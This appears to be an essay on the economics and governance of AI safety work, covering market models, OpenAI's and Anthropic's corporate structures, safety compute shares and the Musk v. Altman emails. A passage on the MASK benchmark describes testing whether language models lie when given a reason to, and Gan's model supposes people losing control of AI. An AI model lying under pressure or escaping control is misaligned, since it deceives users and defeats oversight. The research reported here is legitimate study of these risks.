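Investors don't always lose money on safety work, because customers will pay for some of it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) presents a mathematical model of how much safety work a profit-seeking AI company would provide and how much its business customers would add.

Tsoy considers a company that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. Sometimes the chatbot does damage, perhaps by giving a traveller bad legal advice about a cancellation, and the agency faces fines or a damaged reputation. The AI company first chooses how much safety training to give the model, then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies then decide how much training to add before competing for travellers.

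An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

*c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β*

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and *b* measures how expensive accidents are. The AI company provides *n* units of safety training and the agency adds *k*. The exponent *ρ* is between 0 and 1 because general training data is less suited to an agency than the agency's own data. The exponent *β* determines how quickly training reduces accidents.

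The AI company pays for all its training but recovers only part of the benefit through fees, because each agency bargains to keep some of the gain. Suppose ten agencies pay flat subscriptions, the AI company captures half of the gain, *ρ* is one half, and training data costs everyone the same. By Tsoy's formulas, the company would choose 6.25 units of training, although 25 units would maximise everyone's combined profit. The agencies would gladly pay for more training as a group, but they negotiate separately.

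This shortfall doesn't necessarily make the chatbot less safe. With *ρ* at one half, 6.25 units from the AI company are worth 2.5 to each agency, and 25 units are worth 5. If each agency does best by reaching a total of 8, it adds 5.5 units when the company supplies 6.25, and 3 when the company supplies 25. Travellers get an equally safe chatbot either way, but the ten agencies together add 25 more units in the first case to replace the 18.75 that the company left out. The chatbot can be less safe if the agencies do no training of their own, because nobody then makes up the difference.

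An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take travellers from its competitors. Because part of its gain is their loss, each agency spends more on safety than would maximise the agencies' combined profit. With ten agencies whose services are moderately alike (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), cutting an agency's costs by a dollar is worth four times as much to that agency as to the industry. If *β* is 1, the agencies aim for twice as much safety training as would maximise their combined profit. But adding agencies also shrinks each one's profits, and with them the amount it is willing to spend on safety.

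Tsoy's model covers ordinary accidents but not catastrophes. It also assumes that safety training never makes the product less useful and that the AI company isn't liable for accidents. The liability assumption matters less than it seems, because when Tsoy moved part of the agencies' existing liability to the AI company, the company charged higher fees and nobody changed how much they invested. The model therefore gives good reason to expect even companies that care only about profit to fund safety work that customers notice.

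Profit gives a company too little reason to prevent catastrophes, whose victims would mostly be neither customers nor shareholders. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that even the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company can't lose more than it has. Suppose one worth $1 trillion runs a 1 percent risk of a disaster that would cost the world $10 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $10 billion, so profit alone wouldn't justify spending more than that to remove the risk. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It affects careful and careless companies alike, and it gets worse as the possible disaster gets larger.

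### Can a legal structure hold investors off?

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a "capped-profit" arm in 2019 to raise money. The arm's first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could take out up to $1 billion. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. The cap could have sent the nonprofit a lot of money after a huge success. Until then, investors had as much reason as ordinary shareholders to want higher profits, so the cap did little to relieve commercial pressure.

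OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Nearly all the staff, who had a sale of their shares pending, threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal authority to remove him, but it couldn't run the company without the staff.

Investors' money can change the rules meant to restrain it. In March 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, with the right to reduce the total to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI completed its restructuring that October and replaced investors' capped returns with ordinary shares.

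The investors didn't get everything, though. OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's control but dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a stake of about 26 percent and the power to appoint the company's directors. Under the agreement with the attorneys general, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding safety and security questions. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) predicts that OpenAI may ask to change the agreement if the structure gets in the way of a share listing.

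OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic's has been from the start. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic says its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and the company's stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors can therefore give up some profit for safety without breaching their duty, but they don't have to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors balance these interests, so the people the company is supposed to benefit cannot.

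Anthropic has two further defences. The first is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and choose a majority of its board. The second is a single share that belongs jointly to seven of the founders and carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Any four of the seven can decide how to cast those votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the founders lose this power only if the number of them in the arrangement stays below three for 90 days. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, and can do so without losing any votes.

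Public shareholders therefore can't vote out the founders or force Anthropic to release a model its leaders consider unsafe. This protects against one kind of pressure, but it isn't good evidence that the founders are putting safety before money, because founders in many industries like to keep control. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares, by a count that Lichtenberg cites. Such shares protect founders' decisions from investors whether or not those decisions favor safety. Mark Zuckerberg, who controls a majority of the votes at Meta, has used that freedom to spend heavily on more capable AI.

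The trustees should be a check on the founders, but thezvi concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule them. He also thought the trust looked better suited to running a company well than to overseeing AI safety. The four trustees Lichtenberg listed in October 2026 were a health charity executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. None had built a career in AI safety, though they may be excellent judges of evidence.

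Some investors also have influence that doesn't depend on votes. Amazon and Google own non-voting shares in Anthropic and sell it computing capacity, under contracts worth $110 billion and $111 billion. They also compete with Anthropic, which told investors that the two companies could favour their own AI models when pricing or allocating that capacity. Employees have a different kind of influence, because much of their pay is in shares and they can leave if the share price collapses.

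### Do warnings of danger raise a company's value?

Harrison Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst who accused AI companies of building a wall around their sector, thinks talking about danger makes their shares more valuable. If so, a company might escape the conflict between safety and investors. Rolfes told the Associated Press, in an article carried by the Los Angeles Times, that the companies' calls for caution seem designed to win over investors before share listings. He argued that the largest companies, by presenting themselves as the safest bet, attract capital that might have gone to smaller rivals and win computing deals with firms such as Nvidia and Google.

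Warning about AI's dangers could help a company attract money in more than one way. If AI is powerful enough to threaten humanity, it is probably powerful enough to make a great deal of money. A company that talks about danger may also seem more trustworthy to a bank or hospital that wants a reliable product. Boston 25 News reports that Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising safety, and calls the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential, in some ways, the company's main selling point.

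A company also risks little by mentioning extinction to investors. thezvi observed that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. The same is true of every other investment, so an investor gains nothing by selling Anthropic to buy something else. A lawsuit or a product ban, by contrast, hurts one company and leaves other investments intact. Investors may therefore ignore a warning of human extinction but sell when they hear of a much smaller risk to revenue.

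Some investors will fund a company that brands itself on safety and promises to ignore short-term sales. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and promised to release nothing until it had built a safe AI far more capable than people. The company raised $1 billion that September and another $2 billion in April 2025, when investors reportedly valued it at $32 billion even though it had no product or revenue.

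But Sutskever was already one of the most famous researchers in the field, and investors may have been paying for him. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, also had no product when it raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation in July 2025, and safety wasn't its main promise. Safe Superintelligence received the higher valuation, but comparing two start-ups with different founders can't show how much of that came from the word "safe". Its investors were also betting on superintelligence, which would be a major gain in capability.

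Other investors think a commitment to safety could lower a company's value. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some might value Anthropic's shares less highly because it is a public benefit corporation. Rolfes's own firm, PitchBook (2026), gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8.0 before the company published its share filing. It expected the filing's details to move the score to between 5.5 and 8.5, so the score could fall much further than it could rise. The open questions included whether the founders would have control and whether the trust would keep its status.

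The filing describes several ways that safety failures could reduce Anthropic's revenue. A serious accident at any frontier company could bring public backlash and strict regulation to the whole industry. A failure of Anthropic's own safeguards could damage its reputation for being careful. Jay Ritter, who studies listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of such risks are common in share filings.

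One of the disclosed risks had already come true. The US government wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic refused. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon later designated the company a security risk. Nolan reported that Anthropic warned investors the dispute could seriously damage its reputation and lead customers to delay or cancel purchases. A limit that Anthropic presented as responsible had put sales at risk. Some customers may have bought more because they admired the refusal, but the filing doesn't quantify either effect.

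Rolfes's claim is plausible for general warnings about how powerful AI is becoming, but much less so for commitments that would stop a company from selling something. Proving even the first part would take evidence that isn't public, such as investors' memos explaining what they were paying for, or records of why large customers chose one company over another. Share prices may eventually help, because public trading in Anthropic's shares will let economists check whether they rise relative to other technology shares after its leaders give a new warning. Economists will have to exclude days when the company also announces a new model, because the model could explain a price rise.

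## How much of the work is safety work, and can it be told apart from capability work?

Frontier companies rarely publish how they divide their compute, but Anthropic published its split for one week in July 2026. About 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research went to safety work, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. For research by AI agents, the share was about 12 percent. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists what counted as safety work: alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluation.

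Safety's share of Anthropic's total compute must be smaller, because the 6 percent figure leaves out the chips that serve customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) calculated from the company's accounts that serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. If the other 73 percent went to research, safety work took about 4.4 percent of the total. At that share, safety work would account for roughly $240 million of the $5.56 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter.

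The estimate covers a single week, and Gan notes that it rests on best-effort labels. Compute is also an imperfect measure of effort. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* points out that some safety research depends more on people than on chips. A researcher who spends a month reading a model's answers for signs of deception uses very little compute, while one training run can occupy thousands of chips. A company could put a fifth of its researchers on safety and still report that safety used a much smaller share of its compute.

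The safety share also depends on how shared work is counted. Anthropic counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. Suppose that out of 100 units of research compute, 6 serve only safety, 14 serve both equally and 80 serve only capability. Anthropic's rule gives a safety share of 6 percent. Splitting the shared work evenly gives 13 percent, and counting all of it as safety gives 20 percent. The 14 is invented, and Anthropic's real figure for shared work isn't public.

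Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a stricter rule for regular, audited disclosures, under which any work that improves capability at all counts as capability work, even if it also improves safety. This rule would put the human-feedback training that OpenAI's alignment team developed entirely on the capability side. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give, so they want each company to describe a random sample of about 30 projects it classed as non-capability work, which would let readers judge the labels. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises something similar, with outside evaluators working inside the company to monitor these figures.

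### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. Its goal was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by then, spread over those four years.

OpenAI's promise was based on a fixed amount of compute, so even if the company had kept it, the promised compute would have become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI secured more. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units in 2023 and set aside 20. If its total then doubled every year, it would have had 800 units three years later, and the 20 would have been 2.5 percent of the total.

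The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had been struggling for compute. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Most of this evidence comes from people sympathetic to the team, but Leike made his complaint under his own name.

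That August, Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. This differed from the first promise because a company-wide total can include filters that block harmful requests and tests of products before release, neither of which shows how to control a superhuman system. OpenAI could have kept the second promise while breaking the first, and Altman gave no breakdown that would let outsiders check.

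The episode is good evidence that safety research lost out when chips were scarce. It is weaker evidence about motive, because OpenAI may have meant the promise in 2023 and then found, after ChatGPT's success, that every team wanted the same chips.

### Papers, people and grants

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project that tracks scientific publishing, estimated in *Still a drop in the bucket* (2025) that safety articles made up about 2 percent of all AI research from 2018 to 2023. The number of safety articles roughly quadrupled over those years, but the rest of AI research grew quickly too. The total includes a lot of work unrelated to frontier models, such as software that reads X-rays or sorts fruit, so the 2 percent figure is weak evidence of how OpenAI or Google DeepMind divides its work between safety and capabilities.

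Counts of safety staff are rougher still. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worldwide did technical safety work full time at companies, non-profits and universities. He counted mainly people concerned with catastrophic risks. OpenAI and Anthropic together now employ more than 9,000 people, though many of them work in sales, finance and other jobs that are neither safety nor capability work. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune in 2024 that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on the long-term safety of very advanced AI, and that resignations had cut the number to about 16. A company that counts content moderation and security as safety would give a much higher number for the same staff.

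Outside funding for AI safety is tiny compared with private investment in AI. McAleese estimated that Open Philanthropy, then the largest charitable funder of AI safety, spent about $46 million on it in 2023. Stanford University's AI Index put private AI investment in the United States that year at $67.2 billion, more than 1,400 times as much. In 2023 the British government also committed £100 million to a new AI safety taskforce, which became the AI Security Institute. These sums are three years old, and the OpenAI Foundation has since pledged $25 billion to health and what it calls AI resilience, some of which could pay for safety research.

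But private investment also pays for safety work. If Anthropic spends anywhere near the rough estimate of $240 million a quarter on compute for safety research, it alone now spends more in three months than Open Philanthropy gave the whole field in 2023. Moving money out of frontier companies would therefore not necessarily increase the total amount of safety research, though it might increase the part that doesn't depend on those companies' approval.

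### What companies study less than universities do

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared generative AI papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They searched OpenAlex, an open index of research, for papers from January 2020 to March 2025 with terms such as "language model" or "GPT" in the title or abstract. They added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, then used an OpenAI model to help sort the papers. Of 9,439 papers, they classed 1,178 as safety and reliability research, meaning work that identifies or reduces harms from AI or makes models more dependable. A paper with four authors, two from OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

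Safety made up 16 percent of the companies' papers and 12 percent of the universities'. This counts against the idea that researchers who move to companies stop working on safety, but it doesn't settle the matter, because companies choose what to publish. If a company writes 16 safety papers and 84 others, then withholds 30 of the others for competitive reasons, safety's share of its published papers rises from 16 to 23 percent even though nobody has changed what they work on.

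Strauss and colleagues also found that company research concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, while universities did most of the influential work on ethics and bias. They then searched all the papers for keywords linked to risks in actual use, which appeared in 4 percent of the companies' papers and 6 percent of the universities'. The table converts their counts for the seven largest areas into papers per 1,000.

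| Topic, by keyword | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 15 | 5 |
| Medicine | 15 | 6 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy, including made-up answers and coding errors | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction and gaming of rewards | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 4 | 3 |
| Disclosure, audits and standards | 4 | 5 |

The companies neglected some of these topics but not all of them. Relative to their total output, they published about a third as much as universities on misinformation but twice as much on accuracy. Companies and universities published on persuasion and disclosure at about the same rates, but those rates are based on very few papers. Companies published 6 papers on persuasion and related behaviour, and universities published 16. None of those 22 dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although families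 had already sued Character.AI, a chatbot company, over harm to teenagers.

Commercial interest explains part of the pattern well. Companies study made-up answers because customers notice them and stop paying. They have less commercial reason to study misinformation, which mostly harms people who aren't customers. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies also have reason not to publish findings that could hurt sales or be used in a lawsuit.

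Comparative advantage explains other parts at least as well. Aligning a frontier model requires access to the model and a lot of compute, which companies have. Universities run hospitals and employ doctors, so it makes sense that they write more about medicine. Only 26 percent of the medical papers and 18 percent of the finance papers found by the keyword search were classed as safety research, so a company's smaller number of papers in those fields may show only that it was less interested in medicine or finance.

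Comparative advantage and commercial interest predict different research where companies have both the better data and a reason to stay quiet. Companies hold the records of what millions of people say to chatbots, so comparative advantage predicts that they would lead research on whether chatbots manipulate or addict their users. They didn't, at least in public, which favours commercial interest, or fear of lawsuits, as the explanation. But companies may have studied these effects privately, and Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, the documents in which companies report safety tests of new models.

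They also think concern about human extinction led the companies to treat the model itself as the source of danger and to neglect the products built around it. If so, some of the imbalance comes from researchers studying what they sincerely fear most, and paying them differently wouldn't remove that part.

### When a safety score measures ability

Sorting papers by topic assumes that work labelled as safety improves safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues tested the related assumption that benchmarks presented as tests of safety measure something other than general ability.

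They collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the single weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the difference between models as possible. For a model tested on *k* benchmarks, the sum is

*capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_k z_k*

Each *z* is how far above or below average the model scored on one test, and each *w* is that test's weight. A model that does well on one of these tests usually does well on the others, so this one number captured about three-quarters of the variation in scores.

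Next they ranked the models by capability score and again by their score on each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. With *n* models and no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

*ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))*

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Take five models ranked 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on safety. Four of them are out by one place, so the sum of *d²* is 4, and *ρ* is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

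Several well-known safety benchmarks had correlations of about that size, including ETHICS, which tests moral judgement; TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions; and MT-Bench, which grades a chatbot's answers and is often used to measure alignment. On WMDP, which tests knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks, the correlation was close to −0.9, because more capable models know more and so score worse on safety. The correlation was only about 0.2 for one measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and it was also weak for tests of social bias.

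A high correlation means that a company could expect a better score just by training a bigger model, so readers learn little about its safety work from a higher TruthfulQA score alone. Still, a capable model that avoids misconceptions is safer in that respect. The correlation also doesn't rule out an effect from safety methods. Human-feedback training, for example, improved OpenAI's models in ways that size alone had not.

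A low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark is good either. Scores assigned by coin toss would have a correlation near zero, but they wouldn't measure safety.

In later work, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) designed a benchmark to measure honesty separately from accuracy. *The MASK Benchmark* first asks a model a question neutrally to establish what it believes. It then asks the same question in a situation that gives the model a reason to lie, and counts the answer as dishonest if it contradicts the earlier one. A model isn't penalised for being sincerely wrong. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Anyone who had treated TruthfulQA as a test of honesty would have concluded that models were becoming more honest as they grew.

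The choice of benchmark also affects incentives. If capability work raises safety scores too, a bonus for better safety scores would reward that work twice instead of correcting the imbalance in Holmström and Milgrom's two-task model.

### Researchers who want more safety work

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Seventy percent thought society should give AI safety research more priority than it had, up from 49 percent in a similar 2016 survey. The questionnaire defined safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks beyond what improving capabilities already achieves. That definition excludes much of what Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

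Incentives are an obvious possible explanation for why 70 percent of respondents want more safety research but only a few percent of papers are about safety, though the gap alone doesn't prove it. Supporting safety research in a survey is much easier than changing fields, which can mean giving up years of expertise. The respondents may also have meant that other people should do the work. A computer vision specialist can consistently think that the world needs more safety researchers and that she would make a poor one. The question also asked about priority relative to the present level, so a researcher who wanted safety's share to rise from 2 to 3 percent gave the same kind of answer as one who wanted it to rise to half.

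A gap like this can appear even where no company is involved, because most of the benefit of safety research goes to other people. Suppose a safety project would cost a researcher $50,000 in lost career prospects and be worth $200 to each of 1,000 colleagues. They would all like to see it done, and the total benefit of $200,000 exceeds the cost, but nobody volunteers because whoever does the work gives up $50,000 and gains only $200. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) makes a similar point about companies: a firm bears the large upfront costs of safety research while many of the benefits go to others, so the industry does too little of it. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and has an interest in the remedy he favours, but the economic argument is standard.

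The survey suggests that many researchers would probably welcome more safety work, and that something other than indifference keeps the amount low. To find out how much pay contributes, a funder could offer safety posts to a random half of a group of qualified applicants, at the salaries they would otherwise earn in capability work, and see how many accept and stay.

### What would more safety compute buy?

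Whether 6 percent is too little depends on what a larger share would achieve and who would have to give up the compute. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model to answer both questions. It follows one company through an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. A regulator divides the company's compute between capability research (*x*), safety research (*s*) and customers (*i*), with

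*x + s + i = 1*

The starting split is 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, because a company learns something just by studying the models it runs. The other half grows with the square root of safety compute. Relative to the starting split, safety knowledge therefore builds up at a rate of

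*½ + ½ × √(s / 0.05)*

Doubling safety's share to 10 percent speeds up learning by only 21 percent. Learning early helps most because what the company learns reduces every later risk.

The catastrophe in the model is that people permanently lose control of AI. Gan takes the starting probability of 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and doesn't present it as an estimate. If customers give up enough compute to raise safety's share to 14.8 percent, they lose about 11.5 percent of the value of their service during the 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 58 percent. Using more of the safety compute early lowers it to 51 percent, with the same loss of value to customers. If the starting probability is 25 percent, the plan that uses more compute early lowers it to 14 percent.

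Taking the compute from capability research has more complicated effects. Halving that research would delay the end of the period by about four months, because progress in the model depends on the square root of research compute and the company keeps adding chips. The delay gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also exposes people to the risks of existing AI models for longer and makes customers wait for better ones. Under Gan's main assumptions, the compute should come from what customers would otherwise use, provided the company can use its research chips to serve them once the research is finished.

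That answer reverses when capability research takes more than about 64 percent of compute, because slowing it then loses little time. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that its extra safety compute should come from capability research. But the 73 percent also includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64 percent.

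Anthropic told investors that demand for its compute had historically exceeded supply. Gan infers that the company could sell more of it to customers but uses it for research instead, so it must value that research more than the revenue it gives up. If that is right, today's sales don't explain why so much compute goes to capability work. The explanation might be the hope of larger sales later, the wish to stay ahead of rivals, or a belief that the research is worth doing. The company in Gan's model has no profit motive, so we can't use the model to tell which explanation is right.

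The overlap between safety and capability work makes it harder to regulate well, even for a regulator who doesn't care about profit. Gan asked how well a regulator could do by fixing the shares of safety and capability work in advance, without knowing how productive safety research would be. With the customers' loss still limited to 11.5 percent, the fixed shares kept the probability of catastrophe within 0.15 percentage points of what an informed regulator could achieve, as long as safety work didn't also advance capability. When it did, the probability was up to 5.9 points higher than an informed regulator could achieve. Safety work then sacrificed less capability than it appeared to, and a regulator who had known that would have chosen more of it.

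## What did OpenAI's founders say in private about money, safety and control?

Private papers are among the better ways to check whether a stated motive is a pretext, and a lawsuit has made many of OpenAI's public. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and gave it about $38 million, according to *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026). In 2024 he sued the company, Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of abandoning its nonprofit mission. The papers released in the case, Musk v. Altman, include emails, text messages and pages of Brockman's private journal. They show what four founders (Altman, Brockman, Musk and Ilya Sutskever) told each other while they were raising money, hiring staff and falling out.

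### The plan of 2015

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that he thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works". He added that the project would of course support all regulation. Musk replied two hours later that the idea was probably worth a conversation, according to Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

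This was the race argument, which holds that powerful AI will be built anyway, so careful people should build it first. Whether the argument is sound is a separate question from why Altman made it. In his email, he named a rival and a way of paying people well. He didn't name any danger, though he did ask whether AI could be stopped, and people rarely ask that about something unless it worries them.

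A month later Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. Safety would be "a first-class requirement", and five people would govern the lab. Researchers would get a competitive salary and equity in Y Combinator, so their financial gain would be "uncorrelated to what they build". Y Combinator's value depended mostly on its small stakes in many start-ups. A researcher who held back a dangerous model for a year would therefore lose nothing on those shares, but might lose a lot on shares in the lab itself. Altman wrote that this should remove some of the conflict. He had seen the problem behind the first charge before OpenAI existed, and his remedy for part of it was sensible.

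In the same email, Altman advised waiting until the lab was under way to release an open letter on AI regulation. He suggested saying then that the work had made him think about what constraints the world needed. Someone who wanted regulation might choose that timing because more people would listen, but it would also suit someone who wanted the new lab to look responsible.

In November Musk objected to the pay plan, writing that combining Y Combinator stock with a nonprofit salary "muddies the alignment of incentives", and suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it, according to emails published by OpenAI (2024). He didn't explain his objection, but he may have meant that a charity's staff shouldn't profit from an outside investor's success. But shares in an ordinary AI company would have given them a direct stake in what they built. Altman also promised that the board would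 have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity, and that researchers' contracts would mention this rule.

### Bidding for researchers

In his first offer letters, Brockman promised $175,000 a year. Three days before the launch, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the public announcement, OpenAI's first public statement of its mission, was to attract top talent. In his draft of the announcement, Musk admitted that the pay was low compared with what others would offer and expressed hope that the best people would care more about the goal.

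On 11 December, the day of the launch, Altman heard that Google's DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers". He asked Musk whether he could raise each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. He thought that the mission motivated all of them, but that a rise would show OpenAI meant to look after them. Within hours he reported that the team felt great and was joking that DeepMind's offers didn't have "do the right thing" on their side. The next day OpenAI raised every salary by $100,000, or 57 percent, and asked each person to promise to ignore counteroffers.

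In February 2016 Brockman sent Musk a list of what rivals were paying or offering. The table compares that list with OpenAI's terms but leaves out the stock that OpenAI gave its founding team.

| Researcher | Pay or offer elsewhere | OpenAI's terms before stock | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Schulman | $250,000 (DeepMind) | $275,000 | +10% |
| Andrew Tulloch | $800,000 (Facebook) | $300,000, including a $125,000 target bonus | −63% |
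| Ian Goodfellow | $765,000 (Google) | $275,000 | −64% |
| Wojciech Zaremba | About $1.25 million (Facebook, verbal offer) | $275,000 | −78% |

Each member of the founding team also received 0.25 percent of Y Combinator's stock. Brockman expected a 0.12 percent stake to be worth about $750,000 in eight years, but he valued it at only $125,000 because staff couldn't sell until then. By his method, each founding team member's stake was worth about $260,000 and might eventually sell for about $1.6 million. Even if Zaremba had counted the whole $260,000 as first-year pay, he would have made $535,000, less than half of Facebook's offer.

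These gaps are much larger than the 20 percent that Scott Stern's biologists gave up for the freedom to publish. At least one founder seems to have accepted a very large cut. But the December raise had turned Schulman's cut into a small gain, and Tulloch and Goodfellow had not yet accepted, so their rows show only the cuts OpenAI was asking them to take. Tulloch, whom Meta would try to recruit with a far larger package in 2025, was close to accepting but worried about the drop in pay. Goodfellow said money wasn't his main concern, though he wanted to be able to buy a house near San Francisco.

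Brockman asked Musk whether to hold firm on pay offers. Musk told him to raise them and do whatever it took, because otherwise DeepMind would beat them. Two years later Brockman reported that OpenAI was losing people, "but pretty much only on comp", which suggests that the mission hadn't made up for the lower pay for those it lost.

OpenAI's openness was also useful for hiring. In January 2016 Musk forwarded a warning that publishing AI research might increase the danger. Sutskever accepted much of the point, saying that if AI improved very suddenly, and a safe system was harder to build than an unsafe one, open publication would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. Until then, he said, sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes", and Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

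So the founders gave a practical reason for openness in private that they didn't advertise. They were less secretive about the limits of openness. That March, Brockman drafted an answer for *Wired* magazine saying that giving research away was best in the short term but might not be later, because some technology could be too dangerous to share at once.

### The dispute over control

In 2017, while training software to play the video game Dota 2, OpenAI found that it needed far more compute than it had expected. Sutskever wrote that July that less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. OpenAI then had 55 staff and 600 of the specialised chips used for training. According to Brockman's messages, Musk thought a nonprofit had been the right structure early on but might not be any longer, and Brockman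 and Sutskever agreed.

They then disagreed over who would own and run the new company. Musk wanted more than half of the equity, according to a text from Shivon Zilis, his go-between with OpenAI. On 13 September he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He expected eventually to have about a quarter of the influence on a board of 16. Brockman and Sutskever had told Zilis that a firm guarantee against any one person having absolute control of AGI was non-negotiable.

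On 20 September Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", which Brockman also signed. Sutskever and Brockman wrote that Musk's terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They said that OpenAI existed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", and that they shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, might create one. They argued that it therefore made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator himself.

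Brockman and Sutskever also admitted that during the negotiation they had let the idea of "financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions. They wrote that they hadn't pressed Musk about control because they thought their equity was good enough. They had a reason to sound contrite, since they were trying to keep both Musk and Altman, but the admission was embarrassing and specific, which makes it more believable. It is the clearest private statement in the case that money distorted a decision about safety. That decision was about who would control AGI, though, not whether researchers did safety or capability work.

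In the same email, Altman's colleagues also asked him why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, whether AGI was truly his main motivation, and how it connected to his political goals. They had worked with him for almost two years and still couldn't tell, so outsiders with a few dozen of his emails should be cautious about judging his motives.

Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise he would be a fool providing free money for their start-up. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. But in Brockman's notes of a conversation on 6 November, Altman said his views were weakly held and that if Brockman and Sutskever wouldn't be happy in the nonprofit, they should work out a "b-corp", or public benefit corporation. Musk left the board in February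 2018. A year later OpenAI set up its capped-profit arm, which let staff share in its own returns and so ended the separation between pay and product that Altman had planned in 2015.

### Brockman's journal

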